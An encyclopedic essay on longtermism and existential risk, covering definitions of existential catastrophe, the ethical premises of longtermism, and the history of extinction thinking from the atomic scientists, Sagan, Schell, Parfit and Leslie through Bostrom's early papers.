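# Longtermism and Existential Risk: The Leading Advocates, Their Organisations and Their Key Writings

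## What longtermism and existential risk mean

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people face today. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The two ideas developed together, and many of the same people defend both. Philosophers at the University of Oxford did much to define them. Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper, and Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves later worked on the ethical case for giving weight to the far future. Much of the support came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and acts on the findings.

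### Three disasters and three terms

Extinction risk, the narrowest of the basic terms, is the risk that humanity dies out. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) therefore restricts the concern to premature extinction. She also does not consider it a disaster if Homo sapiens evolves into another species, provided that the successors share the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter so much.

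A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a disaster that humanity would survive but never recover from. If such an event happens, it is called an existential catastrophe. Most authors cite Bostrom's definition, which covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable future development.

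A pandemic that killed half of humanity, some four billion people, would be a global catastrophe. But about as many people would survive as were alive in the mid-1970s, and they could rebuild unless the losses set off something worse. The pandemic would therefore be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) breaks any extinction risk into three steps: how it starts to cause damage, how it reaches the scale of a global catastrophe, and how it then reaches everyone. This pandemic would complete the first two steps but not the third.

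A collapse of civilisation with no recovery is also an existential catastrophe, because the loss is permanent. In Greaves's version, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and advanced technology never returns. People might live like this for a very long time, so a definition that mentions only extinction misses the case. If civilisation did recover, the same disaster would not be an existential catastrophe, but a survivor in the first years could not know which of the two had occurred.

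That difficulty is especially serious for a world dictatorship that falls after some centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start with a harsher case, in which a totalitarian regime uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the takeover did most of the damage. Under Bostrom's definition the catastrophe is the takeover, which seems right. They then give humanity a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss of potential was not permanent, and on Bostrom's wording it is hard to say that an existential catastrophe happened. Yet everyone alive at the takeover had the same reasons to prevent it as they would have had to prevent extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord attribute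 the problem to the assumption that potential is either intact or gone, when it can also shrink.

### Catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) therefore propose another definition, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction" of the future's expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3.

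The same calculation applies to the dictatorship. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, a future spent entirely under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1%, the figure in Greaves's version of the case. If a free future looked certain before the takeover, expected value was 100. Afterwards it is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0, which is 1. The takeover destroys 99% of expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if the regime falls three centuries later. The regime's fall would then be a huge gain in expected value, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event existential hope.

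The definition is awkward because it measures a loss against whatever value was left. If the last chance of escape disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a second existential catastrophe, although on the figures above it destroys one unit of value and the takeover destroyed ninety-nine. A reader therefore can't tell much about the size of a loss from the label alone. The phrase "a large fraction" also has no fixed meaning. Greaves suggests 90% but would accept 50%.

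The definition also depends on which kind of probability is used to calculate expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, whereas Greaves tentatively favours the probabilities that the available evidence supports. Her choice raises a problem if, for example, a regime is permanent but only its inner circle knows this. When the public learns the truth, its estimate of the future's value drops sharply, so a careless version of the definition would count the discovery as the catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by counting only the losses that an event would cause, not those it merely reveals.

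Most authors have still kept the word "potential". Greaves thinks this is harmless, because the two definitions are equivalent on the most workable reading of the word. There is also a case for Bostrom's requirement of permanence. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could match that from extinction, but people in the field don't worry about this kind of event, and requiring permanence excludes it. The definitions agree in ordinary cases, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise writers to say "extinction risk" wherever that term is adequate, because everyone understands it.

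### The three premises of longtermism

Longtermism is a claim about priorities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, MacAskill based his argument for it on three premises: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and we can make a difference to the world they live in. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* makes the same case at length.

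Greaves and colleagues support the first premise with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. If nothing else is at stake, it seems clear that one should save the two. Economists discount future money partly because they expect people to be richer later and to benefit less from each extra pound, but pain does not become less important in that way. Someone can accept all this and still give special weight to family and friends.

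Greaves and colleagues support the second premise with a calculation. They assume that ten billion people live in each century and that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which they put a billion years away. Surviving all ten million centuries would mean 10¹⁷ people, so a 0.1% chance of doing so gives an expected 100 trillion. This is more than 10,000 times the number now alive, and it excludes any settlement of space. The figure depends heavily on the 0.1%, which is a judgement about how confident anyone can be, not a measurement.

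Doubters usually attack the third premise. The effects of most actions become impossible to trace within decades, so we may be unable to predict how our actions will affect the world millennia from now. Greaves and colleagues grant this for many actions, but argue that some states of the world tend to last once they come about. They compare the world to a putting green in a high wind, where the ball rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one of these lasting states, so lowering its probability is a predictable way to affect the distant future. This reply is most convincing for extinction. Values and institutions have often changed in the past, so the claim that they will become fixed for a very long time, a state called lock-in, needs a separate argument.

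Together the premises support the claim that the long-term future should be one priority among several. Strong longtermism is the stronger view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he felt very confident in the weaker claim, but found the stronger one "much more controversial" and was less happy to defend it in public. He and Greaves had nonetheless written the main academic paper in its favour. Thornley's *Summary* of that paper separates a claim about which actions have the most value from a claim about what people ought to do.

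The second claim does not follow from the first. A passer-by may refuse to ruin his clothes to fetch a child's football from a pond, even if fetching it would have the better result, but he must go in if the child is drowning. Greaves and colleagues argue that longtermist work resembles the drowning case, because the benefits are so large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. How much society as a whole should spend is a separate question. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and leave open whether a more demanding form is true.

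### Whether extra lives add value

How bad extinction would be depends on how one values lives that might never exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so extra happy lives add value and extinction is bad partly because it prevents all the good lives that might have followed. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but never being born harms no one. Greaves and colleagues describe the contrast as one between improving people's lives and creating good lives.

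People who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness may not regret the loss of the future. Greaves notes that some writers would welcome early extinction even on the total view, because of what humans do to other animals. But she also cites philosophers who think extinction would be enormously bad for reasons that don't depend on adding up wellbeing.

Counting future people can change whether reducing an extinction risk is more cost-effective than giving to the best short-term charities. Greaves and colleagues take from a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny the estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. If 100 trillion expected future people count, the system saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. If only the eight billion people now alive count, it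 saves 4,000, at $5 million each. Greaves and colleagues estimate that the best short-term charities save roughly four lives per £10,000. The asteroid system is therefore more cost-effective than those charities under the first assumption, and more than a thousand times less cost-effective under the second.

### Where the two ideas come apart

A danger likely to strike within a few decades poses a much greater expected harm to people now alive than killer asteroids, which are very rare, so someone can work to prevent extinction without considering the distant future. Scott Alexander (2022) argues in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that lectures on the moral standing of future people are a roundabout way to alarm an audience about something that may soon kill them and everyone they know. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* gives the hypothetical example of workers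 on a bed-net programme who discover a malaria parasite likely to end humanity within the lifetime of people now living. The workers would need to convince others that the parasite was real, but they would not need a philosophy of the future to do so.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They also argue that one prominent longtermist argument goes too far, because it would also require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. They conclude that a democratic government cannot base its policy on that argument.

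Concern for people now alive may justify spending a good deal on existential risk without making it the top priority. In the discussion of *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the price to beat is $234 billion per percentage point of risk removed. With eight billion people alive, a percentage point is worth 80 million lives in expectation, so that price is about $3,000 per life, close to what the best charities achieve. It is uncertain whether anyone can reduce the risk that cheaply. The same discussion includes doubts that past efforts on risks from artificial intelligence, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm. Whether the argument for putting existential risk first needs to count future people therefore depends on the size of the risks and the cost of reducing them, and the field has never agreed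 on either.

A longtermist can also care more about the quality of the future than about humanity's survival. Such a person aims for a trajectory change, which is a lasting change in how good the future is, other than a change in whether humanity survives. For example, advanced AI systems could make important decisions for whole societies and, because their code can be copied, last indefinitely. The values built into them might therefore shape the future permanently. Greaves and colleagues recommend working on trajectory changes to readers who doubt that extinction would be bad.

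The recommendation is weaker than it looks for someone who strictly holds the person-affecting view. Almost anything that changes the course of history also changes who is born, so a better future would mostly contain different people, and it would not be better *for* any of them. The argument does work for people who hold a looser version of the view, which says it matters that whoever lives, lives well, and for people who mainly want to prevent miserable lives.

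*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of existential-risk research, describes three overlapping waves. The first drew on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. Longtermism and effective altruism shaped the second, after 2009. The third came out of disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and focuses less on ethics. Beard and Torres add that many scholars have moved between the waves without noticing any great change in their views. An existential-risk advocate is anyone who works to reduce these risks, for whatever reason. Longtermists are people who accept the claim about the future, however they think it is best to act on it.

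Both kinds of people belong to the history that begins in 1945. Some belong because they founded an organisation, others because they introduced a concept or wrote something that later authors had to answer. Bostrom did all three. Several critics belong only because later authors had to answer them, including some who think the field should never have developed as it did.

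## Scientists and philosophers who wrote about human extinction, 1945 to 2001

Novelists had imagined the death of the last human since the early nineteenth century, but few scientists treated extinction as a practical problem before the atomic bomb. Physicists who had worked on the bomb were among the first to do so. Philosophers mostly came to the subject later and asked how bad extinction would be, and for whom.

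### The atomic scientists

In June 1945 scientists in Chicago who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, helped produce the Franck report. It predicted a costly arms race and argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Beard and Bronson (2023) recount in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that four months later the same circle published the first issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Its founders thought that governments would behave responsibly only under public pressure, so they set out to educate the public.

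In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project scientist, drew the Doomsday Clock for the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The hands stood at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight representing global destruction. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the editor moved them to three minutes to midnight. They reached two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. The clock became famous because anyone can understand it, but its setting is a judgement, not a probability, so nobody can check it against events.

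The philosopher Bertrand Russell took the warning to a much larger audience. He gave a BBC talk, "Man's Peril", in December 1954 and, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, decided that scientists should next issue an authoritative statement. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) and nine other signatories warned that humanity might not survive a war fought with H-bombs, mainly because of radioactive dust. They contrasted this with the destruction of London, New York and Moscow, from which the world might recover in a few centuries. They were already distinguishing a global catastrophe from an existential one, although they had no terms for the distinction.

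The Russell-Einstein Manifesto called for the abolition of war. It welcomed a ban on H-bombs as a first step, but predicted that both sides would start building them again as soon as fighting broke out. It also said that the word "mankind" was too vague and abstract to move people, and asked readers to think of themselves, their children and their grandchildren, whereas later longtermists invoked people living thousands or millions of years in the future.

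The manifesto relied on "the best authorities" and gave little evidence that the dust could kill everyone. Brian Martin, a critic who was also active in the peace movement, wrote in *The fate of extinction arguments* that many people had believed in extinction by nuclear war for decades before anyone published a careful argument for it.

The manifesto had lasting political results. In 1957 Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where the first one met. The conferences gave scientists from both sides of the Cold War a way to talk to each other. Beard and Bronson credit them with vital background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

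### Nuclear winter and 500 trillion people

In the early 1980s the astronomer and broadcaster Carl Sagan and four colleagues found a danger from nuclear war that looked worse than radioactive dust. Sagan (1983) described it in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Burning cities send up black, oily smoke, and firestorms lift some of the soot into the stratosphere. The soot absorbs sunlight, heating the air around it and leaving the ground below cold and dark. The heating also changes atmospheric circulation, carrying fine particles across the equator within weeks. A fall of 12 to 15°C would wipe out American wheat and corn.

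Earlier studies had estimated that a major nuclear war would immediately kill between several hundred million and 1.1 billion people. Sagan expected vast numbers of the survivors to starve, including in countries far from the fighting. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, at a time when the two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic ones. If he was right, a country that launched a large first strike would destroy itself even if the other side never fired back.

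It was much less certain that such a winter could kill everyone. Forty biologists who met in April 1983 to assess the findings said only that they could not exclude human extinction. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported milder cooling from a more detailed model and judged the most extreme outcomes very improbable. Later models have again produced severe cooling. But even the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, which predicts that most people on the planet would starve, grants that extinction is debatable.

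Sagan also asked how much worse extinction would be than a war that killed several hundred million people. Some commentators had called the difference one order of magnitude, since the world's population was about ten times as large. He thought that the count should include people who would never be born. He assumed that the population stays constant, that an average life lasts about 100 years, and that humanity survives for roughly ten million years, which he took as typical of a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 lifetimes of that length. He did not state the size of the population, but his total implies five billion, slightly more than were alive in 1983:

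5 billion × (10,000,000 ÷ 100) = 500 trillion people.

If a smaller nuclear war kills 500 million, extinction costs a million times as many lives, which is the ratio he gave.

Sagan's total depends on round numbers, and it falls to 50 trillion if humanity lasts one million years. He also did not reduce it to allow for the chance that something else would end humanity first. Multiplying his original total by the 0.1% chance of long survival that Greaves and colleagues used in the calculation described earlier gives an expected 500 billion people. That is still a hundred times the population of 1983, so his main point holds even under a very pessimistic assumption, provided that unborn people count at all.

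### Jonathan Schell and the unborn

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), published a year before Sagan's article, the American journalist Jonathan Schell tried to explain why unborn people should count. The book began as a series of essays in *The New Yorker*. Schell asked readers to compare two catastrophes. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions, but a few million people survive on a habitable planet and may one day restore the population. In the second, a substance sterilises everyone and does no other harm, so nobody dies early but humanity disappears. Schell concluded that extinction involves a loss separate from the individual deaths, and he called this loss "the second death".

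Schell was less sure how to describe the wrong. Killing a person is murder, but he could not name the crime of preventing countless people from being conceived, or say who its victims would be. The philosopher Jeff McMahan reviewed Schell's book in "The End of the Future", published in the *London Review of Books*, and found two answers in it. Schell sometimes treated the existence of people as simply a good thing, and sometimes spoke of wanting the unborn to exist for their own sake. McMahan replied that both answers give some reason to keep humanity going, but not the reason Schell was looking for. He compared the choice between extinction and survival with the choice between keeping humanity on Earth alone and spreading it more widely. If the point is to have more good lives, settling a second planet of the same size should matter about as much as saving the first, which few people believe.

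Schell also argued that, although nobody knew whether a nuclear war would cause extinction, we should act as though it certainly would. He held that the stake was infinite in human terms, and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity. But if every fraction of the stake is infinite, a 1% risk is as bad as a 50% risk, and a government has no reason to prefer a policy that reduces the risk from 50% to 1%. The argument would also count against disarmament if disarmament carried any chance of ending in extinction. Sagan's total is enormous but finite, so it can be used to compare such risks.

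Schell's account of why the danger is permanent has held up better. He imagined a world council that destroys every nuclear weapon, then the factories, then the factories that make the factories, and finally the blueprints. Each step delays rearmament, but people who know the physics can start again. Schell saw no way to make humanity forget it, so he concluded that no generation would ever be entirely safe and that only a lasting political arrangement could contain the threat.

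### Sidgwick, Parfit and the 99% war

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already given a utilitarian answer to Schell's question about the crime. Utilitarians judge acts by the happiness they produce. Beard and Torres note that Sidgwick was the first to describe human extinction as "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". He made the remark while discussing celibacy in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. One person may harmlessly choose not to have children, but if everyone made that choice, the species would end. Sidgwick added that his judgement depends on the common belief that human life contains more happiness than misery.

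Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, gave the idea its best-known form at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes, ranked from best to worst: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He wrote that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was very much greater.

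Derek Parfit argued that human extinction would prevent almost all of civilisation's possible history. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If the whole of that possible history were a single day, he wrote, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds, if civilisation is 5,000 years old).

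Parfit expected agreement both from utilitarians, who would regret the lost happiness, and from people who care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. The highest achievements in all three probably lie ahead. His conclusion therefore does not depend on a utilitarian theory of value, though it needs several other premises.

Parfit's ranking depends on the survivors of the 99% war having a good chance of recovering. With a world population of five billion, the war leaves 50 million people. Suppose that peace guarantees Sagan's 500 trillion future lives and that the survivors have a 50% chance of achieving the same future. The 99% war then eliminates 250 trillion expected future lives, on top of the immediate deaths, and killing the survivors removes another 250 trillion. The difference between peace and the 99% war is therefore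 almost equal to the difference between that war and extinction. At a 90% chance of recovery, the second difference is about nine times the first, and it becomes "very much greater" in the way Parfit meant only when recovery is close to certain. A reader who thinks that civilisation would probably never recover should rank the differences the other way round, even if they agree with Parfit about ethics.

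The future must also be good on balance, as Sidgwick had said, and extra centuries must go on adding value. Parfit had worked on the question of added value earlier in the book. He rejected the view that only the total quantity of happiness matters, because it implies that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He considered limiting the value that extra people can add within any one period. Each new century could then add value of its own, so a long future would still be better than a short one. But he found that the same lives could make an outcome very good if they were spread over many centuries and very bad if they all fell in one, because the limit would apply to the value of happiness in each century but not to the badness of misery. He could not believe this. In his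 final years he was still searching for a satisfactory theory, which he called Theory X.

The most disputed premise is that it matters whether future people exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson had rejected it about a decade before Parfit's book. In a line that Beard and Torres quote, he wrote that utilitarians "are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Narveson thought that duties are owed to someone, so a child born into misery has a complaint, but nobody is there to complain if a happy child is never conceived. If he is right, Sagan's 500 trillion future people do not count in the comparison. The 99% war kills 4.95 billion people and extinction kills only 50 million more, so the difference between peace and the war is 99 times the difference between the war and extinction, which is close to what most people believe.

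Parfit's main objection to person-affecting views was the Non-Identity Problem, which arises because large policies change who is born. Suppose that a government uses up natural resources and leaves people two centuries later much poorer, though their lives are still worth living. The policy has made none of them worse off, since they would not have existed without it, yet it still seems wrong. This does not show that Parfit was right about extinction, because someone who holds the looser person-affecting view described earlier can condemn the policy and remain neutral about whether there are any future people. Parfit's stronger reply to such a person is his appeal to science, art and justice, which does not depend on counting happy lives. His closing pages later strongly influenced Toby Ord.

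### John Leslie and the doomsday argument

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, brought together the dangers and the ethics of human extinction in *The End of the World* (1996). He covered nuclear and biological war, pollution, disease, asteroids, volcanic eruptions and exploding stars, as well as dangers that few philosophers then took seriously, including nanotechnology, intelligent computers and physics experiments that might destroy the space around them. He also considered some philosophical views dangerous, because people who believed that nothing is worth striving for, or that only existing people count, might not bother to prevent extinction. Leslie put the chance that humanity would survive the next five centuries at perhaps 70%, a figure he based on personal judgement rather than a statistical method.

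He also defended the doomsday argument, which he credited to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. Suppose that someone starts with only two hypotheses. There is a 5% chance that humanity will end fairly soon, after 500 billion people have lived, and a 95% chance that about 500 trillion will live, as Sagan's estimate would have it. On a common estimate from the 1990s, some 60 billion people had been born so far. If we reason as though each of us were a random member of the human race, the chance of being roughly the 60-billionth person is 1 in 500 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 500 trillion on the second. Our place in the order of births is therefore 1,000 times as likely if humanity ends soon. Weighting each hypothesis by its starting probability gives

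(0.05 × 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.98.

A 5% risk has become a 98% risk, and nobody has learned anything new about weapons or asteroids.

Many readers feel that we cannot treat ourselves as random members of the human race, because we could not have lived in another century. Leslie answered with a story in which an experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. Someone who receives an emerald but doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, because if everyone bets that way, 5,000 people win and three lose. The story supports betting on the larger group, but both groups exist in it, whereas the doomsday argument concerns people who may never exist.

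The physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks used that difference in an objection he published in 1992. If 500 trillion people will live instead of 500 billion, there are 1,000 times as many opportunities for any of us to exist. Our existence therefore favours the longer future by 1,000 to 1, and our early position favours the shorter one by the same factor. The two cancel, and the risk returns to 5%. Leslie rejected Dieks's premise, which philosophers later called the self-indication assumption. Awkwardly, anyone who accepts it must strongly favour every theory on which more people exist, before looking at any other evidence.

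Leslie did not conclude from the doomsday argument that doom was almost certain. He thought the argument is weaker if the world is not deterministic, since there may then be no settled fact yet about how many people will live. He also stressed that the argument only multiplies one's initial estimate of the risk, so efforts to reduce the known threats still make a difference. Nick Bostrom later drew on both Leslie's survey and Leslie's work on the doomsday argument.

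### Bill Joy, and what these writers lacked

Leslie's estimate reached a wide audience through Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay for Wired, Joy cited the 30% figure and warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large factories, but Joy feared that small groups would soon need only knowledge to do comparable damage, and that their creations could copy themselves. He proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

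Schell had already given reasons to doubt that Joy's plan would work. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret from Germany, and many of them refused. Joy's plan needed governments to agree not to build a weapon and also to stop people from learning how to build it. He could point to the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and the treaty that followed, as evidence that governments can make such agreements, but this example gives much less support to the idea that they can stop people from learning.

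These writers had no common term for what worried them. Russell and Einstein wrote of "universal death" and Schell of "the second death". The philosopher John Somerville, who founded an international association of philosophers on the subject in 1983, preferred "omnicide". All three terms refer to killing or dying, so they leave out permanent collapse and permanent tyranny. The Bulletin and Pugwash were well established but focused mainly on nuclear weapons. No institute existed to study every threat to humanity's survival.

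There was no shared research programme either. Specialists in nuclear war, asteroids and disease worked separately and had little reason to compare their risks on a single scale. Between 1982 and 1984, Schell, Sagan and Parfit all compared a war that leaves survivors with the end of humanity, but they published in a general magazine, a foreign-policy journal and a work of moral philosophy respectively. Beard and Torres date the field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, because most earlier work dealt with particular threats and he treated existential risk as one subject. Leslie fits that account least well, since he had surveyed the whole range of threats six years earlier. Beard and Torres name him and the cosmologist Martin Rees among the most notable contributors to the field's foundation.

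## Nick Bostrom's papers and the first books on global catastrophe, 2002 to 2013

Nick Bostrom came to study human extinction through the doomsday argument and transhumanism. Born in Helsingborg, Sweden, in 1973, he studied philosophy, mathematics and physics before taking a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000. His thesis dealt with observation selection effects, which distort our evidence because we can only observe a world in which we have survived. For example, humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that planets like ours are safe, because nobody lives on the planets where life died out. The doomsday argument, which John Leslie defended, raises the same kind of problem. Bostrom concluded that the argument might be sound in theory, but that some of the conditions for applying it to humanity do not hold.

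Bostrom took his idea of what humanity stood to lose from transhumanism. In 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. In April 2001 he spoke about extinction at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he told the institute's readers that his paper was a "beefed-up version" of the talk. He was in the philosophy department at Yale when the paper came out in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He then moved to Oxford, where he later founded the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote *Superintelligence*.

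### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A worldwide recession affects everyone, but people recover from it. Genocide permanently destroys a people but leaves the rest of humanity alive. He reserves the term "existential risk" for dangers that threaten all of humanity and allow no recovery.

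He gives several reasons for treating these risks separately. People have learned to handle fires, epidemics and accidents by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. Protection against one is also a global public good. Every country benefits whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. Because decisions depend on what people know at the time, a danger can count as an existential risk even if it later proves imaginary. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere.

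Bostrom divides existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by the closing lines of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". A bang is sudden extinction, for example after someone releases microscopic robots that copy themselves and consume the biosphere. In a crunch, people survive but never develop much further. This could happen if civilisation collapsed after using up the easily reached coal, oil and metal ore that survivors would need to rebuild.

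Shrieks and whimpers happen to civilisations that have gone beyond present human limits. In a shriek, such a civilisation achieves only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable. For instance, the first person to have their mind copied onto a computer might use their new speed and intelligence to take over the world and stop anyone else from following. A whimper is a slow loss of everything we value. Bostrom imagines a population of digital minds that multiply very quickly. Those that only work and reproduce outcompete those that spend time on play or other unproductive activities, and the winners might not be conscious.

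The definitions of the last three classes all use the word "posthuman", which Bostrom applies to a society of people with greatly enhanced minds, bodies and lifespans. A crunch is any future in which humanity never becomes posthuman. A peaceful and prosperous world that kept today's technology for a million years would therefore count as an existential disaster, and Bostrom lists "technological arrest" as one way a crunch could happen. Many people who care strongly about preventing extinction would not consider such a world a disaster. Unlike the idea of extinction, these classes therefore include a controversial view about what makes a future good.

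He also ranks the bangs in rough order of probability, as a starting point for discussion. He puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, which few people in the field would now do, and nuclear war second. The third is that we live in a computer simulation and someone switches it off, followed by badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses. Asteroids and runaway global warming are at the bottom.

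Bostrom thinks it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He describes calculating such a figure by estimating the probability of each disaster and subtracting the total from one to find the chance of success, but he gives no probabilities for the individual disasters. His 25% is a personal judgement, like Leslie's 30% over five centuries, and the two can't be compared directly because Bostrom set no time limit.

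### Maxipok and the order of inventions

The 2002 paper ends with a rule of thumb that Bostrom named maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can completely rule out extinction, so the worst case is the same whatever we do, and under maximin we should enjoy ourselves while we can.

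Maxipok can also conflict with maximising expected value, because it treats all okay outcomes as equally good. Suppose one policy gives humanity an 81% chance of an okay future worth 100 units, and another gives an 80% chance of an okay future worth 150. If disaster is worth nothing, the expected values are 81 and 120, but maxipok favours the first policy. The rule is reasonable if people can affect humanity's chance of an okay future much more than they can affect how good that future is. Anyone who hopes to bring about a trajectory change will doubt that. Bostrom did not present maxipok as an absolute principle, and he accepted that people have other moral aims.

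Bill Joy had proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom thought that a ban would probably fail if the technology was profitable and needed no rare materials, since a single breach could end the world. He proposed instead to influence the order in which technologies arrive, a policy he called differential technological development. Governments would speed up vaccines, sensors and protective equipment and slow down work on biological weapons, so that the defences were ready before many people could mount an attack.

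Bostrom applied the same reasoning to superintelligence. Although he ranked it fourth among the ways humanity might go extinct, he concluded that it would be good to get it early, because we will have to face its dangers sooner or later and it could help reduce other risks in the meantime. This is persuasive only if superintelligence would be about as dangerous whenever it came. If more years of preparation would make it safer, there is a case for delay, and the 2002 paper does not work out which consideration is stronger.

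Bostrom's most contentious recommendation was that powerful states should be ready to use force, pre-emptively if necessary, against a country that refuses to regulate a technology capable of destroying the world. In his example, dangerous nanotechnology is about to spread and no defence exists, so disaster is nearly certain unless someone acts. He required only that the force be no greater than needed, and he suggested compensating the people of the country attacked. Real governments would have to rely on disputed forecasts, and a wrong forecast could start an unnecessary war.

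### Lives lost by waiting, and why safety comes first

The 2002 paper says that the stakes are enormous without saying how large they are. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated them for a future in which people settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support ten billion people:

10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people.

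If lives last about a century, 10²³ potential lives are lost for every century of delay. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so that is about 30 trillion potential lives a second. Bostrom gives the figure as more than ten trillion.

A larger estimate assumes that people live as computer simulations. Machinery built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and Bostrom took 10¹⁷ as a typical estimate for a human brain. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸, which raises the loss per century by a factor of a quadrillion. The larger estimate also assumes that simulated people have experiences and matter as much as anyone else. Nobody has built anything close to the machinery. Bostrom asked readers to take from both estimates only that the numbers are huge.

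A utilitarian might conclude that the most important task is to settle space as quickly as possible. Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay costs only the years of delay whereas extinction costs the whole future. Suppose that the settled future would last a billion years at a constant level. Its value is then proportional to its length, and one percentage point of extinction risk costs

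0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10 million years' worth of value.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that, from a utilitarian standpoint, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonisation by "over 10 million years", because galaxies last for several billion. By that measure, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than ten parts in a billion, or a millionth of a percentage point.

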